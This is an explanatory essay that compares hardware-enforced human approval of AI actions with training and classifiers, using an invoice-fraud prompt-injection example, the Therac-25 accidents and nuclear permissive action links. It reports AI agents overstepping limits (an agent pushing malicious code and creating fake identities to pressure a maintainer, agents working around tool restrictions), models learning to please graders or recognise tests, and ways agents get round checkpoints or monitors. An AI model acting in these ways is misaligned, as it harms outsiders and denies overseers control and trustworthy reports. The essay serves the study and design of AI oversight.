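# Hardware-enforced human control of AI compared with constraining the AI itself

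## Restricting the AI or restricting who operates it

People who build or run an AI system can limit the harm it can do in two broad ways. AI-side constraints restrict what the AI does, by training it to refuse certain requests or by running software that blocks certain actions. Operator-side constraints restrict who may use the AI or authorise its actions, by making those actions depend on particular people and on equipment the AI cannot operate. Many systems combine the two, but AI-side constraints depend mostly on how well developers have trained a model, while operator-side constraints depend mostly on whether the right people hold the right keys and pay attention.

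### One invoice

Suppose a building firm uses an AI agent to handle its bills. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, a command line, email or a payment account. This one reads the firm's inbox and sends payment orders to its bank. An invoice for $48,000 arrives from a long-standing supplier, and an employee in accounts tells the agent to pay it. But a fraudster has hidden an instruction in the file, in white type on a white background, to send the money to a different account.

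That hidden line is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a similar case in which a job applicant hides an order to approve the application inside a CV. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands apart from data. A language model doesn't separate the two, because it receives the employee's request and the invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

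The earliest place to stop the payment is inside the model. Developers can train it to give little weight to instructions it finds in documents. If the training works, the agent pays the old account or reports the discrepancy. This training aims to improve alignment, the degree to which an AI's own behaviour follows what its developers and users intend.

The firm can also run a filter outside the model that inspects each payment order and blocks suspicious ones. The filter may be another trained model, which can make its own errors, or a fixed rule, such as allowing the agent to pay only accounts already on the supplier list. Such a rule is still an AI-side constraint, because it restricts what the agent does, but it does not depend on any model's judgement. It would stop this fraud, but it would also block an honest payment to a supplier that had changed banks, and someone would then have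 to decide whether to allow that payment.

That decision can happen at an approval gate, where a service holds a specified action until it has received and checked a person's approval. This arrangement is called having a human in the loop. The bank sends the payee, account number and amount to the finance director's phone and waits. Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting, in an account written with the security-key maker Yubico, describes a commercial version in which the decision maker receives the request through a separate channel, sees the sum and the vendor, and confirms with a hardware key. In the invoice case, the director sees the supplier's familiar name above an account number she has no particular reason to remember.

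This fraud does not exploit the login. An authorized employee signed in with the correct password and gave a legitimate order. The firm uses the login to control who may start the agent and how much of the firm's money the agent can reach during that person's session.

The chip that runs the model is furthest from the invoice. A manufacturer or a government could require a compute licence, a signed permission that lets an AI chip run up to a stated amount of work or until a stated date. If the licence expired, the model would stop all its tasks, including this payment. Until then, the fraud could go through, because the licence limits computation and contains no information about invoices.

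"Guardrail" is the everyday word for most of these measures, but it is too broad to be useful on its own, since a vendor who promises "guardrails" could mean any of them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) splits guardrails into intrinsic ones, which shape what the model is disposed to do, and external ones, which limit what the agent can do whatever its disposition. It counts learned classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs as intrinsic. The approval gate and the supplier list are external.

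### What the bank has to check

An approval gate gives little protection if the agent can open it. The weakest kind is an instruction telling the agent to ask before paying more than $1,000. The bank will carry out any order it receives, so the gate works only if the agent follows the instruction. For coding agents, *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints enforced by the software around the model from those that exist only as instructions. A "skill", a reusable file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular task, can remove a checkpoint that is only an instruction and can guide the agent around one that software enforces.

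It also matters who runs the gate. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that the owner of a guard on the agent's own machine can switch it off. Such a guard also doesn't protect the other parties the agent deals with. The researchers argue for placing the check where one party's action takes effect on another, which for an invoice is the bank, and they recommend a protocol that they designed for this purpose.

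The bank then needs evidence that the director, not the agent, approved the payment, and a digital signature supplies part of it. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its glossary entry *digital signature* that a properly implemented signature proves where the data came from and that nobody has altered it, and prevents the signer from later denying the signature. The director's phone holds a private key and uses it to compute the signature from the payment details. The bank checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes a digit of the account number after she signs, the check fails.

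However, the signature shows only that the key was used, not who used it. If the firm had stored the key on the laptop where the agent runs, the agent could sign for itself. The key should therefore be on a trusted device, which is outside the agent's control, shows the request to a person and signs the approval. The bank cannot look inside the phone, so it asks for attestation, which is signed evidence from the device about which keys it holds and what software it runs. NIST's entry for *attestation* describes the process as signing measurements stored securely in hardware, which the requester then validates.

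Something else has to authenticate that evidence, and the chain ends at a root of trust, usually a key belonging to the manufacturer. One definition in NIST's entry *roots of trust* is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The bank trusts that root without verifying it. If the manufacturer's key leaks, a forger can use it to attest to a device that does not exist.

In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) formally model this arrangement and prove that a trusted device, or an equivalent such as a visit to a bank branch, is necessary once the agent controls the user's computer. Their model leaves out how the service words a request and whether the user reads and understands it before pressing the button.

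### Approving an action, authorising a person, licensing a machine

People discussing human control of AI often fail to distinguish between these permissions, which differ in how much they allow. The director's approval covers a single payment of a specific amount to one account. The employee's authorisation covers everything that employee does with the agent until somebody withdraws it. A licence on a chip covers any computation that anyone runs on it, up to the limit.

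Logging in and approving are especially easy to confuse because the same hardware security key can be used for both. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* (2026) explains that touching the key at login proves who the user is, while touching it on a request to change a database proves that a person authorised that change. Once a session is open, an agent acting with the user's permissions can start hundreds of consequential actions without another touch. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that overseeing an agent requires the power to revoke its authority mid-task and to stop individual calls, neither of which is possible through a consent screen that appears only before the work begins.

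Who does the approving matters too. Many agents simply ask their user, which, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes, blurs the line between user and overseer. The accounts employee who wants the invoice off his desk becomes the check on whether it should go out. (That paper uses "human in the loop" more broadly, to include people who label data or give feedback. The narrower sense, in which a named action waits for a person, is the one that matters for control.)

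Authorising users can prevent some harms that approving actions cannot. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and vetted uses. This is meant to stop a user from getting help with, for example, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the model answers such a request in text, there is no action for a bank or other outside service to hold for approval. Because the answer itself is harmful, the provider's best chance to prevent the harm by restricting operators is when it decides who can use the model.

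### Five threats

Shah and colleagues sort risks by adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. An honest mistake, such as an agent misreading $4,800 as $48,000, has no adversary, and they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most such mistakes. The table below uses finer categories, because an outsider with a stolen password and a dishonest finance director are both misusers but require different restrictions. It lists what each restriction could do if it worked as designed.

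| Threat, in the invoice example | AI-side constraints | Approval of single actions | Authorisation of users | Hardware licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent: it diverts the money for ends of its own | Training could remove the cause; a filter or fixed rule could block the payment | Could stop the payment, if the agent has no other route to the money | Little effect on an agent already at work | Could halt the model altogether |
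| Agent hijacked by a third party: hidden text redirects the payment | Training to disregard embedded instructions; filters; fixed rules | Could stop the payment, if the approver recognises the wrong account | Does not prevent the hijack; narrow permissions reduce the loss | None, short of halting the model |
| Malicious authorised operator: the finance director pays an accomplice | The model could refuse; a monitor could raise an alarm | Only if a second, honest person must also approve | Vetting beforehand; withdrawal of access afterwards | Only if someone other than the operator issues the licence |
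| Outsider who steals access: an intruder signs in as the employee | Refusals and monitoring, as for any user | Could stop the payment, if the intruder lacks the approver's device | Stronger login; fast revocation | None against a stolen password; could keep a stolen copy of the model off licensed chips |
| Inattentive or deceived approver: the director waves the payment through | A well-aligned agent would propose fewer bad payments; a filter could flag the changed account | None from the approver who erred; a second might catch it | Could reserve approvals for trained staff | None |

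Breckenridge and colleagues treat the misaligned agent and the hijacked agent as one adversary. This makes sense for a gate, since the bank holds the payment regardless of why the agent ordered it. But developers need to address the two causes separately, because teaching a model to ignore instructions in an invoice doesn't correct aims it acquired in training.

Better alignment does not obviously help against a malicious operator, and may make things worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of misuse, either by users who steer an obedient system towards harm or by designers who build it to be easy for them to misuse. For example, an agent that does exactly what its user asks would help a finance director embezzle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that alignment can refer to the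 intentions of developers, of users, of particular communities or of society as a whole. In an embezzlement, those intentions conflict. A gate with one approver also fails here, because the director is the approver. The usual solution is a quorum, a minimum number of key holders who must agree before a permission is valid.

An approver can be deceived without any AI being involved. *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes how an Australian construction firm paid a AU$900,000 invoice in 2024 that came from its supplier's genuine email address. Criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details. The firm's bank later recovered most of the money. If the accounts team had used a hardware key to approve the payment, the key would have produced a valid signature even though the money was going to the wrong account.

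### Can people and hardware carry the guarantee?

If nobody can verify that the model is aligned, people and hardware might still be able to guarantee that its actions are authorised. For the building firm, this would mean that no payment leaves the account unless an authorised person saw that exact payment and approved it. The guarantee requires complete mediation, which means that every route to the protected action passes through the gate. A second bank login saved in the agent's browser would break this condition. Even with complete mediation, an authorised person could still approve a wrong payment.

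The argument for relying on a gate is that it works the same way whatever the agent is trying to do. In case a model is misaligned, Shah and colleagues plan to treat it as an untrusted insider and limit its access, as a security team would with a suspect employee. David C advises designers to constrain a system's actions with safeguards that contain no language model, since an attacker can always reword a prompt. Engineers can also inspect and test a bank's signature check far more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a model's aims.

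The case against relying on human approval is that approvals are only as good as the approver's attention and understanding. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls approving every action impossible, because one user might have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and people who face that many prompts start to approve by reflex. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a prompt that only asks "allow this action?" doesn't show people what authority they are delegating. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as models become more capable than their supervisors, so for sufficiently powerful systems they have AI help the human overseers.

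The remedy in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* is to let routine actions through under a policy set in advance and to send only anomalous ones to a person. That is sensible, but something must decide which actions are anomalous. A finance director can telephone every supplier whose account number has changed if the firm receives ten invoices a week, but at ten thousand, software has to choose which invoices she sees. If that software is itself a model, the firm must again ask whether the model is aligned.

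## Safety interlocks and two-person locks before AI

Engineers had to decide how far to trust software with dangerous equipment long before AI agents existed. Many relied on a hardware interlock, a switch or circuit that physically stops a machine from running unless some condition holds. The interlock on a microwave oven cuts the power when the door opens, even if the timer is still running. Designers of nuclear weapons went further and built locks that stay shut until a person enters a code. An approval gate on an AI agent draws on both designs by blocking an action until a person approves it.

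### A radiation machine that lost its interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) brought the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to market in late 1982. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

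The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current roughly 100 times stronger, because a cone-shaped filter absorbed most of the beam. A turntable carried both the X-ray target and filter and the magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it reached the patient at close to full strength.

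On an earlier model, the Therac-20, mechanical interlocks and independent circuits guarded against this. The Therac-20 had a computer for convenience but could run without it. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and chose not to duplicate all of the older protection, so software checked the turntable and determined whether the beam could come on. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis of the new machine. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

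In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned to the command line within eight seconds. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and for most of that time it did not register edits. As a result, it put the turntable in position for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays. After the beam struck the patient, the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescription, because the radiation detectors had saturated. She pressed P, for "proceed", and the beam struck him again. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same correction and a second patient received a fatal dose.

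The Therac-25 had a human in the loop, in that somebody had to press a key before the beam could resume after a pause. This did not help, because pauses were routine. One clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. On the day of the first accident in Tyler, neither the video link nor the intercom to the treatment room was working. Leveson and Turner conclude that a manufacturer cannot rely on operators to verify that software is working correctly without giving them a way to detect errors.

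The same programming fault existed in the Therac-20, where it hurt no one. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, had a Therac-20 that blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents he experimented and found that certain ways of editing the screen were associated with the blown fuses. The software was making the same mistake, but the Therac-20's independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on. Interlocks can also hide the faults they guard against. The fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, and nobody had traced the problem to a bug.

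AECL was slow to put the hardware back. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the clinic's consultant recommended a separate sensor for the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one too. AECL instead modified the existing switches and the software, and claimed this made the machine safer by at least "five orders of magnitude". In January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose because of a different bug. A counter in the program rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the program skipped its check of the turntable. The following month AECL announced a hardware interlock for the turntable, an independent position sensor and a circuit that would cut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive energy. These would protect patients even from undiscovered bugs, and an official at the US Food and Drug Administration suspected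 that there were more.

Leveson and Turner caution against blaming the accidents on any single cause, and they fault AECL's management and complaint handling as well as its code. They also advise engineers to keep the standard hardware interlocks when they add a computer, and never to build a system in which one software error alone can cause a catastrophe.

However, an interlock can only guard against a dangerous condition that engineers know about in advance and a sensor can measure, such as a turntable in the wrong position. If a doctor prescribed ten times the right dose and the turntable was in the correct position, a turntable interlock would not stop the treatment.

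### Permissive action links

The Therac-20's safety circuits worked without human authorization. A permissive action link (PAL), by contrast, is a lock in a nuclear weapon that keeps the arming circuits disconnected until someone enters the correct code.

Around 1960, US inspectors found aircraft on German and Turkish runways with American nuclear bombs loaded and a local pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) explains that permissive action links (PALs) were mainly meant to keep American control of weapons held by allies and to make captured weapons useless to an invading army, not to stop rogue American launch officers.

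On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). In an attached memo, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before: to stop a psychotic individual, to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, to prevent unauthorised use by troops in a crisis or in combat, and to make a stolen weapon unusable. Wiesner thought that fully achieving the last aim would require developing a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

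The equipment available in 1962 was simple. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical switch that responded to a preset number, and some older bombs would get only a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Wiesner noted that headquarters could, if circumstances demanded, give the number to the American custodian in the field and "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". The protection therefore depended on where commanders kept the number.

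Later designs made the locks harder to guess or bypass. A patient thief could try all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit lock, so designers moved to six and then twelve digits and made the weapon disable itself after too many wrong entries. To stop a thief from wiring around the lock, they buried it deep inside the weapon behind a protective skin. Breaking the skin triggers damage that only the weapons plant can repair. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes "active protection systems" of this kind, along with a command that disables critical parts of a warhead. It claims only that the coded lock itself will "delay" unauthorised people.

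Modern warheads contain a related device that guards against accidents. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes these "stronglinks" as electrical gates that open only on a particular pattern of pulses and lock up on any other. One of them responds to a pattern that signals human intent, which a person has to enter because designers may not store it in the weapon. The finance director's signing key should stay off the agent's laptop for a similar reason, since a machine cannot supply a key it does not contain, by accident or otherwise.

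### The two-person rule

A code does not prevent misuse by someone authorised to have it. The American military therefore also requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense's definition of this two-person rule requires each person to know the task well enough to detect an incorrect act by the other.

Both must also have passed a screening programme. Officials investigate each candidate's background for a security clearance, assess medical fitness, read the personnel file, verify professional qualifications and hold an interview in which the candidate can disclose problems. They repeat the evaluation periodically and remove people who no longer meet the standard. Few companies vet the employees who approve an AI agent's actions anywhere near as thoroughly.

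Missile crews work under a version of the two-person rule. For the Minuteman, which the US Air Force keeps in underground silos, Air Force Global Strike Command says that a code first enables the missile and the two-person crew then gives a "launch vote". Older launch centres had two keys, several metres apart, which the crew had to turn within seconds of each other. The equipment could detect that both keys had turned, but not whether two people had turned them. According to *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025), launch officers worked out how to turn both keys alone. They fastened a spoon to one key, tied a string to the spoon and pulled it while turning the other key.

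### The eight zeros

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch control officer during his Air Force service from 1972 to 1974, according to a National Park Service biography, and later founded a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons. He said that until 1977 crews unlocked their missiles with the code 00000000, which they all knew. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the military replied that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

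Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. In the 1973 manual, the panel's eight dials normally stand at zero, and the launch checklist has a crew member turn a switch without entering a code. The 1978 manual adds a step for dialling in an unlock code. Blair also quotes the 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. The history describes a programme to remove the enable code from the launch centre and send it to the crew only with a launch order.

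The dials are inconclusive, because zero could have been a resting position while the panel supplied some other stored code, in which case the denial might be literally true. The command's history is stronger evidence. If the code was in the launch centre until 1977, crews could enable their missiles without receiving anything from higher authority, whatever the digits were, so Blair appears to be right on the point that matters for control.

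Bellovin points out that this lock was not strictly a PAL, since it controlled the launcher, whereas a PAL is inside the warhead. He was not surprised by the zeros, because the Pentagon worried a great deal that a malfunction would prevent the use of nuclear weapons in a war. He later added that senior generals neither liked nor trusted Kennedy and took his order for PALs as a sign that he distrusted the military. The Pentagon had reason to worry about malfunctions. The official requirement is that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never otherwise, and a jammed lock would prevent an authorised detonation.

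Accounts differ on why real codes were introduced. Bellovin credits Blair, who complained to Congress. In his own paper, Blair writes that the command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer nap on duty and installed the new panels to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. He adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along. The command's history supports Blair's explanation for the codes.

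Commercial approval gates will face similar pressure. If a building firm misses a payment deadline because its finance director is on a plane, it may well ask her to leave her device and PIN with a colleague next time.

### How far the comparison holds

PALs, paired keys and screening protect against accidents and against people who lack authority. The Department of Defense's stated goal is to prevent deliberate launch or release "except when directed by competent authority". A missile crew can use codes to confirm that an order is genuine, but a terrible order can carry valid codes too. An officer might refuse to turn a key, but that protection would come from the officer, not the lock. Similarly, a bank's approval system will let an authorised finance director pay an accomplice.

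AI agents also differ from warheads in ways that weaken the comparison. Unlike a warhead, an agent can plan, and it might persuade a custodian to reveal the code. The designers of PALs planned for a clever thief who had to break into the weapon from outside. A misaligned agent is itself the adversary the lock is meant to restrain, and it may deal with the key holders as part of its ordinary work. For example, the agent that handles the building firm's bills might also write to the finance director to explain why a payment is urgent.

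A warhead also has very few routes to detonation. It can detonate only if current reaches the detonators, and designers can achieve complete mediation physically by enclosing that circuit in a barrier with a couple of gates. An agent with a browser, a command line and an email account has many routes to most goals, and gains another whenever someone installs a new tool. Payments are one of the easier cases, since the money has to leave through the bank. But the agent could still email a supplier and ask it to deliver $48,000 of steel to a different address, and no payment order would reach the bank's gate.

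Disabling the system under attack is also less attractive for a business than for a weapon's owners. A warhead that locks itself goes back to the plant, and its owners lose one weapon for a while. But if a bank froze a firm's account after a few invalid approvals, anyone able to send them could stop the firm from paying its bills.

The largest difference between AI agents and the systems that two-person locks were built for is how often people use them. If a firm required two people to approve every action of an agent that took 1,000 actions a day, and each person spent two minutes on each action, the approvals would take about 67 hours of work a day, more than eight full-time employees could supply. The two-person rule is more practical for rare, important decisions, such as starting a large AI training run, for which some researchers have proposed sign-off by several parties.

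For everyday actions, the Therac-20 is a better model than the warhead. Its protective circuits worked on every treatment and did not depend on anyone's attention. The firm's nearest equivalent is the supplier-list rule, if the bank enforces it and the agent cannot edit the list. The rule would hold at any hour and for any number of payments, but it would not stop the agent from paying a listed supplier for bricks that never arrived.

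## What constraints on the AI itself achieve

A list of approved suppliers works because someone can write down in advance which payments to allow. An agent that edits code, answers email and searches the web does too many different things for anyone to list every acceptable action in advance, so developers depend heavily on trained models to judge what is acceptable. They train the agent itself to behave well, and some add a second model that checks what the agent is about to do.

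### Training, refusals and classifiers

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it will continue a request for a scam email as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then train it on preferences. In the usual method, people choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. If two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), or about 88% when the first scores two points higher. The developers then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

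Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so some developers write their preferences down as a set of principles and have a model use them to compare answers. Developers train refusals through the same kind of process, rewarding the model for declining harmful requests and for answering harmless ones that look similar. Refusals come from the same billions of numbers in the model that produce every other answer, so an engineer can't examine the refusal behavior on its own.

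An action classifier is a separate model that reads each action an agent proposes and allows or blocks it. The AI company Anthropic built one for Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. According to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check, but shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier before they run. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines only the actions the first one flagged. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

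The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from it, because a persuasive agent might talk it into a bad decision, and also hides the documents the agent has read, because they might contain a prompt injection. (A different filter scans those documents and warns the agent about suspicious text.)

Hiding the documents from the classifier can also hide evidence of fraud. In the invoice example, the classifier would receive the employee's order to pay the supplier and the agent's attempted transfer of $48,000, but not the invoice, so it could not detect that the account number came from a line of white text. To catch the fraud, it would need other information, such as the supplier's usual account number.

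### Advantages over a human approver

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would overwhelm two human approvers, but a classifier can check each action as the agent proposes it, at any hour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which the classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than 1,053 human testers did. An early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents.

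A classifier also checks every action that reaches it, at any hour. But some actions may never reach it, and its owner may not notice when it stops covering something. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in classifier coverage in its work on chemical and biological risks.

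The third advantage is that a model can refuse an authorised person, such as a finance director who steals from her own firm. If she asks the agent to invent invoices from a fake company, a well-trained model should decline, and her hardware key will not change its answer. However, the model would have little reason to object if she asked it to pay an ordinary-looking bill from an accomplice.

Action classifiers protect less well against a dishonest user than trained refusals do, because they mostly check whether the user wanted the action. Claude Code's classifier is supposed to block some actions even when the user requests them, such as sending private code to an outsider. But a user can leave the mode that uses the classifier, or run the command themselves. A classifier restrains a malicious user only if someone else, such as the provider or the user's employer, controls it.

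### Results against prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well coding agents resist prompt injection, and published the results in August 2026. The test covered the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were public on 17 July. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led the agent to take an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud.

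None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the classifier running. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review mode, 42 of 720 succeeded (5.83%).

The classifier contributed little to the zero success rate. When Trajectory Labs ran the agents without these checks, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. So the Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own, while OpenAI's reviewer cut the success rate by more than two thirds. Developers can evidently make successful prompt injections rare, though David C may still be right that nobody will fully fix the problem.

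It is less certain how rare successful attacks are. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, seeing no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, a fraudster who sent hidden instructions to 10,000 firms would succeed about 40 times. But the attempts were not independent, because each of the 72 scenarios ran ten times. Counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 4%. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack to its target. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

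Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more harshly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were far more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the miss rate on real traffic could be quite different.

Classifiers also make mistakes when nobody is attacking. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that its user had not authorised, usually to finish its task. The early version of the classifier let through about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example,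 someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### What models did with the classifiers off

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested AI agents that had little besides their training to restrain them. AISI asked the agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents internet access, as it normally did for such tests, to measure their full ability.

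AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

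The conditions were unusual in that nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task within those limits.

AISI researchers later replayed the scenario in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A developer who tested the model only by questioning it would have concluded that it understood the limit. The researchers found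 similar results in other companies' models.

Results from later models do not show whether training is solving the problem. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were in a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

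Anthropic has also found less serious behaviour, which its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that should have required a token or payment, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

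Such reports are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that a contractor had accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. But a first scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of them, so in most of the others Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything real. AISI's figure of nine runs out of 43 has the opposite problem, because AISI had created an unusually good opportunity.

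### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may be part of the cause, since it strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. A model can earn that score by doing what its users want or by working out what the grader rewards. As long as these are the same, nobody can tell from the scores which habit the model has learned.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model does what its grader rewards or what its users or developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that the two differed. Versions from later in the run were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. The run included no safety training, so the tendency may be weaker in the models that companies release.

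Still, the result is a reason for caution about good scores on alignment tests, because a model that has learned to satisfy graders may also score well. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game these tests. She adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

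### Safe because of limited ability

Anthropic nevertheless considers the danger from its current models low, though its previous report rated the same risk "very low". Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models being better at acting covertly, or recognising tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

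METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

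Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If METR is right, these models are currently safe because they lack certain abilities, and their safety will need another basis once they gain them. AI models are improving quickly, and within weeks METR reached a similar conclusion about a different risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk by speeding up AI research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

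This is the best argument for a guarantee outside the model. However capable the building firm's agent becomes, it cannot compute the finance director's signature without her key. It might still persuade her to sign or find a route that avoids the bank. AISI (2026) likewise concluded from its incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was in effect an approval gate, though AISI warned that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

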